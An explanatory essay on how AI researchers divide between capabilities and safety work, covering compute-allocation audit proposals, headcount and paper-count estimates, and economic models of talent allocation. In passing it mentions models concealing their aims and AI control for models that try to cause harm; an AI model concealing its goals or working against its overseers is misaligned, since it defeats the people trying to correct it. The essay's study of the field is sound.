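# How researcher talent gets allocated between AI capabilities and AI safety work

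## What counts as capabilities work and what as safety work?

People who can do artificial intelligence (AI) research can broadly work on either capabilities or safety. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Far more people do capabilities research than safety research. The division of AI researchers between the two is a recent example of what economists call the allocation of talent, the study of why skilled people end up in one line of work and not another.

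A researcher finishing a doctorate in machine learning might have five offers. Two are from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of these is from the lab's pretraining team, which works on the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The other is from its alignment team, which does the part of safety research that aims to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The third offer is from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, like METR in California, and the fourth is from a government institute like Britain's AI Security Institute. The fifth is a university post for which her supervisor has found money.

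A job's private return is what the person or firm doing it gains. For the researcher, that means salary and shares, and perhaps reputation and enjoyment of the work. The social return is what the work is worth to everyone together. The two differ when there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose that on the pretraining team she finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. The lab saves money and its customers get a cheaper product. But if the saving also lets the lab, or a rival that learns the method, build a dangerous system some months sooner, most of the harm falls on strangers. Suppose instead that on the alignment team she finds a dependable way to tell when a model is concealing its aims. Other developers can copy the method and the public is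 safer, but the lab that paid for the work gets only a small part of the benefit. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will estimate both externalities very differently.

How much she contributes by taking the job is a separate question. If the alignment team has one vacancy and a runner-up almost as good as she is, the team gains only the difference between her work and the runner-up's. The runner-up then goes elsewhere, perhaps to another safety job or to pretraining. The counterfactual effect of her choice is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had she chosen otherwise, including where the runner-up ends up. This effect can be much smaller than the value of the work she does. It can also be larger, if she opens a line of research that nobody else would have started and others follow her into it.

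### The task and the employer

The five offers involve two separate decisions, what to work on and whom to work for. The lab's pretraining and alignment teams do different work for the same employer, and they share a stock of chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides such a stock among capability research, safety research and service to paying customers, with assumed starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Gan counts both the training of stronger models and experiments with better methods as capability research, and work that reduces the danger from such models as safety research. Chips given to the alignment team are unavailable to the pretraining team and to customers.

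Outside the labs, too, a researcher's employer is a poor guide to whether she does capabilities or safety work. The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit, and it trains language models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon models, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. The employer does determine her working conditions. A frontier lab can give her its newest models and a great deal of compute, but it decides what she may publish. A nonprofit usually lets her publish more freely but depends on donors for money and on the labs for access to unreleased models. A government institute has influence with officials. A university lets her choose her topic but generally gives her much less compute.

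University work in particular often contributes to both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model accurately report how likely its answers are to be right can help a doctor avoid relying on a wrong diagnosis, and it also makes the model a better product. The professor who invents the method may not have decided whether she was doing safety or capabilities work.

### Where the border is disputed

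Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" means. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) criticizes researchers for using the term inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review for governments, uses it broadly, including the prevention of deliberate misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would limit "safety" to unintended harm and use "security" for attacks and misuse. Under this narrower definition, building filters against requests for bioweapon recipes would not count as safety research. If safety is defined in terms of serious harm, the broader usage fits better, because the harm is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

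The harder disputes concern work that clearly bears on safety but also has other effects. Training on human feedback is the best-known case. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work, because the method offered a way to teach a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. It also helped turn models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which is what customers pay for, and critics argue that it sped up the whole field. The technique itself is not specific to safety or capabilities. Developers can run a similar training loop with a reward for politeness, for refusing to help with a poisoning or for passing a programming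 test, so a researcher who makes the loop more stable improves it for all three.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can produce findings that serve either safety or capabilities, depending on who reads them and what they do next. Researchers try to identify which internal parts of a network carry which concepts, and how those parts combine to produce an answer. If they succeed, a developer could check whether a model that behaves well is doing so for the reasons it gives. But someone who knows how a network does arithmetic may also see why it does arithmetic badly, and fix the problem.

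Tests of dangerous abilities are safety work that can also help capabilities work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as safety research, covering knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, as well as psychological manipulation, autonomy and AI research itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise treats risk evaluation, including dangerous-capability tests, as a large part of the field. Testers have to draw an ability out, because a model that fails a cursory test may pass a thorough one. Better ways of doing this are also ways of getting more from the model, and the *Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A capabilities team can also use a good test of AI research skill as a training target.

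### Intention, topic or effect

One can sort such cases by what the researcher intends, as the definitions at the start do with the words "meant to". This is practical because a researcher knows her purpose when she chooses a job, before anyone can know her results, and because team names and job advertisements record that purpose. But several people can have different intentions for the same work. A researcher may improve human-feedback training because she fears misaligned systems, while her employer pays for it because customers like the outcome. Purposes are also easy to claim, and a company under pressure to do more safety research can find a safety purpose for most things.

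Papers can be sorted by topic without asking anyone, and two people using the same list of topics will classify most papers the same way. But this rule puts all interpretability research in one category, including a study that shows engineers how to fix a model's arithmetic, and it misses work that labs don't publish. Authors can also learn which words will get a paper into a given category.

The social return depends on the work's effect on the world, so that effect is arguably the right test in principle. *Against racing to AGI* borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that makes the test more exact. The safety range is the set of capability levels that developers can handle safely, and the capability frontier is the level they have reached. Technical safety research widens the range, and frontier research advances the frontier. In this model, work helps if it widens the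 range by more than it advances the frontier, whatever the researcher intended. Human-feedback training may have done a good deal of both, so people who agree on how it works can still disagree about whether to call it safety or capabilities work.

A test doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it shows how close the frontier is to the edge of the safe range. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes risk evaluation, safety progress and capability restraint, which is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A test therefore has little value unless someone acts on the result.

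Sorting work by its effects is difficult in practice because the effects appear late, and they depend on who picks up a result and whether someone else would have found it a month later anyway. Our doctoral student can't know them when she answers her five letters. Intentions therefore better explain why people choose the work they do, though effects are still the better way to judge whether they chose well. Neither is enough on its own for an outside auditor, who can't observe intentions directly or wait ten years for the effects.

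### Drawing the line for an audit

Auditors became a practical concern in 2026 because of proposals for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research and development (R&D), safety R&D and outside customers, and that third parties check the reports. Such reports need a rule for deciding which category each use of compute belongs to.

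The most explicit rule comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal of November 2026. A company would first log every job on its chips, with the owner, the code and the data. It would then classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and submit them to an outside auditor. Capabilities compute is compute with "any positive capabilities effects", and that includes work which benefits safety as well. At the centre of the category stand experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation or filtering of data, the training of more capable models, and the company's own use of models in support of these. The rule goes by effect, then, and it breaks ties against the company. An invented disclosure shows the result:

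| Use of compute | What falls under it | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answers to outside users that do not feed back into capabilities | 19% |
| Serving customers, then trained on | Customer use that the company feeds back into its models | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Automatic monitors that look for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | All R&D not in the next row | 64% |
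| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D with minimal side effects on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare, broken or newly installed chips | 7% |

Capabilities work takes 66 percent in this example, because it includes the 2 percent of customer use that returns to training. Safety research has no row of its own. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), as posted on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, treats safety research and non-capabilities R&D as the same thing, but by its definition the two can differ a good deal. For example, human-feedback training that makes an assistant more useful counts as capabilities work, even if the alignment team behind it sincerely means it as safety work.

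Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Their proposal counts a job as capabilities work if it has "any" positive effect, but excludes R&D with "minimal" effects and internal use of a model without "significant" ones. An interpretability project that yields one small improvement to training therefore fits both categories. Evaluations are also hard to classify. The proposal counts them as internal use of models, which it divides between capabilities and safety, but a company may run the same code once to decide whether a finished model is fit for release, or every night to choose among training recipes. The log helps somewhat because it records whether a model's output feeds into training, but it doesn't record when a person reads the score and changes the recipe.

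Dean and Larsen consider this kind of misclassification one of the more worrying ways to cheat, partly because a company can do it without lying outright. To check for it, they would have the company describe a random sample of perhaps thirty of its non-capabilities projects, weighted toward those that use more compute. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can get large capabilities gains from the exempt work.

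In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition under which a cap on capabilities activities would slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their work to escape it. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given piece of work. They exempt "narrow safety activities" and narrow product development, although counting everything a company does as capabilities would meet these criteria. Without exemptions, the cap would leave companies no compute to improve safety with, and would cut off outside users, whose access spreads power and knowledge of what models can do. Westover and Sheffield accept that some harmless work will still be counted as capabilities, and they would consider dropping the exemptions if these prove too hard to judge.

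In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate them, since companies know far more about their own work. It would instead require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. That removes the company's motive, but any capabilities improvement it did publish would still reach every rival at once. Companies might also keep their best code out of the experiments, which would make the safety results less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and later move to about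 25 percent. Its forecast for the higher figure assumes that the required research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly, as if a fifth of the safety work were capabilities work.

The overlap between safety and capabilities work affects policy as well as how the work is counted. In Gan's model, a regulator who fixes constant shares before learning how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would draw a different line. It would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage companies to move resources into safer research or into spreading existing AI more widely only after a threshold is passed. Most capabilities research would stay on the permitted side of that line.

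These rules govern chips and fit people less well. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computation as negligible, which is sensible when the aim is to limit compute, but a theorist who spends a career working on alignment at a whiteboard would barely count. If our student joins the alignment team and improves its human-feedback training, her experiments fall into the same category as those of the pretraining team she turned down.

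## How many researchers work on each?

The most detailed public headcount of safety researchers is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time researchers count as one) worked on technical safety research in 2025. Another 500 FTEs did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. No comparable list exists for capabilities research, so estimates have to rely on staff numbers, job advertisements and papers.

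### Counting people at safety organizations

The author listed 70 organizations that do technical safety work, 67 of them still active, and intuitively guessed the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published research. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest, at an estimated 50 FTEs, and METR has 31. Among the frontier labs, Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Together these three labs account for 85 of the 604 FTEs at active organizations, about one in seven.

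Some readers thought the lab figures were too low. One commenter put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40 people. The author replied that the figures came partly from the labs' research agendas and publications, and covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The author conceded that the figures could be underestimates, since the labs were growing fast and many of their staff may work on safety some of the time.

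The method also misses some people outside the labs. Our doctoral student would be in the count if she joined METR, but probably not if she took the university post and worked on the same problems in an ordinary computer science department, unless her group was already known for safety.

Another commenter noticed that the new post had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true current number might also be 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But the earlier estimates rose partly because the new model gives every organization its 2025 size in every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. An undercount of this size is still plausible because of the part-time lab staff and the academics.

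This shortcut also affects the growth rate. The post fits a curve to the data and gets 21 percent a year for technical FTEs. The organizations on its list that existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, and growing from 386 to 604 in three years is only 16 percent a year. That is too low, because many of those organizations were smaller in 2022. Starting instead from the original estimate of 300 and growing to 600 gives 26 percent a year, which is too high, because the new list includes groups that the old one missed. The true rate is probably between the two. At 21 percent a year the total would reach about 730 in 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the count this year.

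The fivefold rise in non-technical work deserves less trust, because some of it comes from a change in how the author counted. In the discussion under the 2022 post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, five people seemed a good conservative figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, because many of its 21 fellows also worked elsewhere. The 2025 list gives the centre 25 FTEs.

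### Safety staff at the frontier labs

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she called a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, about 373 (3.4 percent) of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety.

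This is more than four times the 85 people the LessWrong post found at three of the same companies about six months earlier. Hiring can't explain much of the gap. Mentat reports roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI, while the LessWrong post lists 15, so the two must be using different definitions. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, policy, trust and safety (policing abuse on a product) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are different jobs. Narrower definitions give much smaller teams. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), for example, reports that nearly half of a narrower group, the safety staff focused on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), had left the company.

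So 373 probably overstates the number of technical safety researchers, although it leaves out people who do such work part-time. Team sizes also vary widely around the average. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there in July. The index relies on public material and a company survey that xAI did not return, so it could have missed a small team that xAI had not publicized, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

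The total of 11,000 employees is itself uncertain. Estimates of Anthropic's staff rose from roughly 2,000 in February 2026 (Olson, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, 2026) to roughly 5,000 by June (Mentat, *The first frontier lab files*, 2026). Either Anthropic more than doubled in four months or the two sources counted differently. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). If it did so and kept 200 people on safety, their share of its staff would fall from nearly 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

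Much of this hiring has little to do with research of either kind. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the labs' open positions in early March for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
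| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3 percent of its listed jobs, which implies about 700 openings in all and perhaps 50 in research. Denain and Hutcheson do not divide the research openings between safety and capabilities, and they warn that postings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs, and that one posting may lead to ten hires or none. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to treat a lab's total growth as growth in capabilities research, since hiring a thousand salespeople lowers the safety share of staff without changing the balance among researchers.

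### What the labs publish

Publications are a way to look at research alone. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a Google language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index by title as safety, capabilities or something else. By the end of 2025, the safety share had fallen markedly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind.

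The result for Anthropic is less damning than it sounds, because the count left out a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. The post also suggests that the people who build Anthropic's products may simply have become more vocal. The samples are small, and a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project.

A bigger problem is that published research tends to overstate safety's share of the work at all three labs. They seldom publish the research that improves their best models, because competitors would use it, but they have good commercial and reputational reasons to publish safety work. DeepMind is a partial exception because it also publishes a lot of natural science research, which is neither capabilities nor safety work and lowers safety's share of its output.

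### Safety's share of all AI papers

Papers are a better guide to researchers outside the labs, who publish most of what they do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards. It uses a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, reliability, fairness or general capabilities.

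| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Some subjects that dedicated safety groups care about hardly appear. For example, AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, has nine papers in eight years. The count leaves out blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where much safety work is published, so in that respect it is too low.

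In another respect, the estimate may be too high. A paper's topic can stay the same while its purpose changes, as happened with training on human feedback. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 preprints on that method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice. A classifier that sorts by topic may still count such papers as safety work. But this can't explain the whole rise. Even if all 457 papers on alignment training were capabilities work and all of them appeared in 2026, safety would still have 542 papers that year, or 4.5 percent, three times its share in 2023.

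A much wider survey comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put safety at 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about the same share for 2018 to 2023, or some 45,000 articles. The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024 and imply about 56,000 safety articles among roughly 1.85 million on AI, or 3 percent. Some of the increase may come from a change in the data, since the new edition uses a revised collection of articles, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

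ETO defines safety research very broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real conditions. This includes explainability, bias and robustness, so a paper on whether a car's vision system works in fog would qualify. Most such papers have little to do with the harms that worry people at METR, so 3 percent is too high for safety research in the stricter sense. The conference data, which put fairness and ordinary reliability in separate categories, give 1.9 percent for the same six years.

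The revision does not affect comparisons of growth rates within the new ETO edition. From 2019 to 2024, American safety articles grew by 66 percent and American AI articles by 35 percent, while Chinese safety articles grew by 365 percent and Chinese AI articles by 119 percent. The safety share of AI articles therefore rose by about a quarter in the United States and more than doubled in China, where it started lower. Over the whole period, safety articles made up 4.5 percent of American AI articles and 1.5 percent of Chinese ones, although ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese.

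### How many people work on capabilities?

The labs don't routinely publish how many of their employees are researchers, so any figure is partly a guess. Roughly a tenth of the openings at Anthropic and OpenAI are for research. Research's share of existing staff is probably higher, because both companies were research groups before they had a sales force. If between a tenth and a half of the four labs' 11,000 employees do research, the labs have 1,100 to 5,500 researchers. Subtracting the safety teams leaves roughly 1,000 to 5,000 people working on capabilities. This range excludes Meta and the Chinese labs, as well as engineers who keep the training runs going but don't have "research" in their job titles.

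The number of machine-learning researchers worldwide can be estimated from submissions to the conferences. They accept between 20 and 30 percent of submissions, so the 12,249 papers accepted in 2025 were chosen from roughly 40,000 to 60,000. Most papers have several authors, but many authors submit several papers and resubmit rejected ones the following season. An estimate of 100,000 researchers seems reasonable, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some of them apply existing methods to medicine or study fairness, but a majority probably do capabilities research, in that they try to make some system work better.

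The safety share depends heavily on which of these totals is the denominator. For the labs, the table below uses the LessWrong post's 85 people as the narrow count and the Bloomberg column's 373 as the broad count. For the world, it uses the post's 604 FTEs as the narrow count and twice that as the broad count, to allow for the suspected undercount.

| Divided by | Size | Narrow count | Broad count |
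|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at the four labs | 11,000 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Lab research staff, if half of all staff | 5,500 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Lab research staff, if a tenth of all staff | 1,100 | 7.7% | 34% |
| All machine-learning researchers | 100,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The 34 percent figure is not believable because it divides a number that probably includes policy and trust-and-safety staff by one that excludes them. The 3.4 percent figure is a poor measure of how research talent divides because its total includes accountants and salespeople. The research-staff rows with the narrow count are the closest match, and they suggest that a few percent of the labs' researchers work on safety full-time. If the narrow count misses half of the safety researchers, the share could be over a tenth. Among machine-learning researchers generally, the share is about 1 percent.

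### Has the safety share risen?

The number of safety researchers has risen, but a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* argued that capabilities research was growing faster, by 30 to 40 percent a year against 21 percent for safety. The commenter cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and said that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers was doubling roughly every two years.

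The staff figures exaggerate the difference, for the reason the job openings show. Paper counts are better evidence, and the number of papers accepted at the three conferences grew by about 29 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. If the number of researchers grew at the same pace, and the number of full-time safety researchers grew by 21 percent a year, safety's share of researchers would have fallen by about a sixth in three years. If safety grew by 26 percent a year, the top of the plausible range, its share would have stayed roughly the same. By headcount, then, safety's share has been flat or falling.

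The conference papers show the opposite by a wide margin, most likely because the two measures count different people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organization or funder. For 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found such a link for only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text it could retrieve. The search misses perhaps a tenth of these links, which is too few to change the result much. Most of the growth has come from researchers who would be missed by a count based on a list of safety organizations. For example, a doctoral student who writes one interpretability paper and three on faster training adds to the number of safety papers if the first is accepted, but isn't counted as a safety researcher.

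The levels also differ strikingly. If 8.3 percent of papers meant 8.3 percent of researchers' time, 100,000 researchers would supply more than 8,000 FTEs of safety work, over ten times the figure in the LessWrong post. Some of that gap must come from classifying papers as safety work too generously, and some from the labs, whose large capabilities teams publish little. But at least some of it is probably real. Safety's share of machine-learning research as a whole has probably grown since 2023, mostly through people who spend part of their time on it and work for employers with no particular commitment to it.

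It is much less clear whether the same has happened inside the frontier labs. Their total staff has grown so fast that safety's share of employees has probably fallen at some of them, but its share of researchers could still have risen. Published work suggests different trends at different labs. Answering the question would require counting research staff by team, using the same method two years in a row.

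## What does economics say about where talented people go?

Economists have studied the allocation of talent mostly in business, law and finance. They usually start by assuming that people choose the work that rewards them best, in money, power or standing, even if other work would benefit society more. The gap between a person's reward and the benefit to society can be especially wide in rent-seeking, effort spent capturing existing wealth instead of creating new wealth. A lawyer who wins a disputed inheritance for a client may earn as much as an engineer who designs a better pump, but the lawyer's work doesn't make the inheritance any larger.

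### Baumol and the rules of the game

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that societies differ much more in what enterprising people do than in how many of them there are. Economists had often suspected that stagnating economies were short of such people. He counted as an entrepreneur anyone who is inventive in gaining wealth, power or prestige, which includes a baron who seizes his neighbour's castle as well as a manufacturer. What these people do depends on what he called the rules of the game, the rewards that a society attaches to each activity. This gave him some hope for policy, because governments can change the laws and taxes that determine which kinds of enterprise are rewarded, even though they don't know how to make people more enterprising.

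In ancient Rome, one of his cases, a Roman of good family could get rich respectably from land, lending or public office. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of the day, came home from his province with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he once called a luxurious yearly income. Trade and manufacturing also paid, but former slaves, who carried a social stigma for life, did much of this work. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, yet historians find little sign of its wide use until the third century AD. Mills spread quickly in medieval France and England, where monks and landowners could profit from them without disgrace. By the early fourteenth century, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris.

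The case shows that a society can have educated people, capital and a useful invention and still make little use of them, but it doesn't show that the rewards were the reason. The historian Marc Bloch thought Rome neglected the mill because it had plenty of slaves. Baumol replied that owners had to feed their slaves, so a mill would have saved them money, but he conceded that Roman landowners may have managed their estates too badly to notice. Rome and medieval France also differed in many other ways, and Baumol picked his cases from periods whose outcomes he already knew. He considered the historical evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because history offers nothing like a controlled experiment.

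The Roman example shows that the rewards include prestige. Roman merchants could make fortunes, but the best-placed Romans still stayed away from commerce. The example doesn't show who responds when the rewards change. Baumol noted that the same people need not switch activities. Those suited to the old activity may lose prominence while others come forward.

### Why the ablest people crowd into one sector

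*The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) explains why rent-seeking and productive business compete for the same people, which Baumol did not. It models people whose general ability would let them succeed at many things. In the model, an employee's pay rises in proportion to ability, but a firm owner's profit rises faster. Suppose a firm takes in 100, pays 60 in wages and leaves its owner 40. An owner twice as able would take in 200 with the same staff, still pay 60 and keep 140, three and a half times as much. She would also want to hire more people, which would increase her profit further.

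Murphy and colleagues write the owner's profit as sAF(H) − wH. Here A is the owner's ability, s the general level of technology, H the amount of labour she hires, w the wage, and F(H) the way output grows with staff. They leave F general, but a specific form shows how it works. Let output grow as H^α, with α between 0 and 1. The owner hires until one more worker adds only a wage's worth of revenue:

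αsAH^(α−1) = w

H therefore grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). At that point wages take a fixed share α of revenue, so profit, like the wage bill, is also proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one half, an owner has to quadruple her staff to double output, and profit rises with the square of ability. If α is two thirds, profit rises with the cube. Income rises more steeply with ability when a person can more easily spread that ability over a larger operation.

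When one sector lets people scale up their work further than another, the most talented people all choose it. A surgeon can operate for only so many hours a day, whereas an inventor can put an idea into a product that thousands of people buy. Market size has a similar effect. Murphy and colleagues suggest that a gifted athlete would do better as the tenth-best tennis player than as the best volleyball player, because many more people pay to watch tennis. The pay contract may matter even more than physical scale. If a team shares the credit, or an employer pays everyone of the same rank alike, the most talented members receive much less than they contribute and have reason to go elsewhere.

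### How much a pay rise changes

A simple example, not from the paper, shows what this implies for pay. Suppose one sector pays 100A and another pays 60A². They pay the same when A is 100/60, or about 1.67. People with a lower A earn more in the first sector, and people with a higher A earn more in the second. If the first sector raises all its pay by 20 percent, to 120A, the dividing line moves only to A = 2.

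| Ability (A) | First sector | First sector after a 20% rise | Second sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 180 | 135 |
| 2 | 200 | 240 | 240 |
| 3 | 300 | 360 | 540 |
| 4 | 400 | 480 | 960 |

The pay rise attracts people with abilities between 1.67 and 2 but nobody with higher ability. The first sector would have to raise pay by 80 percent to attract someone with an ability of 3, and by 140 percent to attract someone with an ability of 4. Most of the extra money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Murphy and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own model, in which the most able person is always the last to change sector.

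Making pay rise more steeply with ability has a larger effect than raising everyone's pay by the same percentage. Suppose the first sector adds 20A² to everyone's original pay instead of 20 percent. A person with an ability of 1 still gets 20 extra, but the dividing line moves to 2.5. This costs more for each able person, and it requires an employer who can recognize ability and is willing to pay colleagues very unequally.

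The example assumes that ability is a single quantity and that people care only about pay. But a brilliant engineer may be a poor negotiator, and some people would turn down much higher pay to avoid a job they dislike. These differences spread able people across more sectors, and a modest pay rise can then attract a few people at every level of ability. Murphy and colleagues accept that the misallocation is smaller when people have talents specific to certain sectors.

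They also show why the sorting matters for growth. In their model, each generation of firms copies the best methods of the previous one, and the quality of those methods depends on the ablest person running a firm at the time. The later firms don't pay her for copying them. If rewards rise faster with ability in rent-seeking than in business, the ablest people become rent-seekers, the best remaining business owner is less able, and growth slows permanently. Lowering the returns to rent-seeking draws only the least able rent-seekers back into business, but they are still abler than anyone already running a firm, so growth rises.

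Talented people can be badly distributed even when nobody is doing harm. If two sectors are equally useful but one rewards ability more steeply, the second most talented person will join the most talented person there, even though she would contribute far more by leading the other sector. Society could therefore gain by moving people between two useful activities.

### Engineers, lawyers and economic growth

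Murphy and colleagues tested the idea on 91 countries. They used the share of college students enrolled in engineering in 1970 as a stand-in for talent in productive business, and the share in law for talent in rent-seeking. They related both shares to growth in income per person from 1970 to 1985. They repeated the analysis for the 55 countries with at least 10,000 students, because small countries often send their students abroad. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

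| Countries and controls | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 91 countries, controlling for income in 1960 | 0.054 (0.027) | −0.031 (0.025) |
| 55 countries, controlling for income in 1960 | 0.125 (0.037) | −0.065 (0.049) |
| 91 countries, more controls | −0.010 (0.023) | −0.024 (0.020) |
| 55 countries, more controls | 0.054 (0.034) | −0.078 (0.040) |

Countries with ten percentage points more of their students in engineering, about double the average share, grew roughly half a percentage point a year faster. The same increase in the share studying law went with growth about 0.3 points slower.

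The engineering effect disappears in the full sample, and falls by more than half in the smaller one, when the regression also controls for investment, primary schooling, government spending and political upheaval. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school, and Murphy and colleagues concede that some countries may "just do things right". The controls might remove part of a real effect, since good engineers could themselves attract investment. But the data can't separate that possibility from the simpler one, that young people study engineering where industry is already doing well.

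The law estimates hold up better under the controls, but all are imprecise, and only the last comes close to twice its standard error. Lawyers do different work in different countries, and much of it, such as making contracts enforceable, helps business. Enrolment figures also count students without measuring their ability, while the theory is about where the most talented few go. The results are compatible with the theory but weak evidence for it.

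### Why a bad set of rewards can last

Baumol treated the rules of the game largely as something a government could change. Acemoglu (1995), in *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*, showed how people's own choices can keep bad rules in place. In his model, identical people choose between running a business and extracting bribes from those who do. Each additional bribe-taker makes business owners more likely to lose part of their revenue, so they invest and earn less. Bribe-takers also earn less as their numbers grow, because fewer owners are left to pay them. Whether more people then turn to bribe-taking depends on which income falls faster.

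In an invented example of the trap, an owner earns 100 when nobody takes bribes. The first person to take them would earn only 90, so nobody does. If half the population takes bribes, an owner earns 42 and a bribe-taker 45, so newcomers choose bribery until so few owners remain that the two incomes are equal. Everyone is then poorer than in the honest society, but no one can gain by switching alone.

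Careers last for decades, so one generation's choices set the rewards that the next one faces. Acemoglu argues, less formally, that prestige also carries over from one generation to the next, because young people learn from the role models around them and people who have committed to an occupation tend to come to respect it. Politics can add to the effect, since a majority of bribe-takers would vote against a larger police force.

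Acemoglu illustrates this with the historian Henri Pirenne's account of medieval trade. Merchants lost their standing in much of Europe when Mediterranean trade collapsed in the eighth century, and they regained it after trade revived. Venice and a few other Italian towns that kept trading never lost their respect for it. In this case esteem seems to have followed what people did for a living, though Acemoglu warns that such comparisons have many pitfalls.

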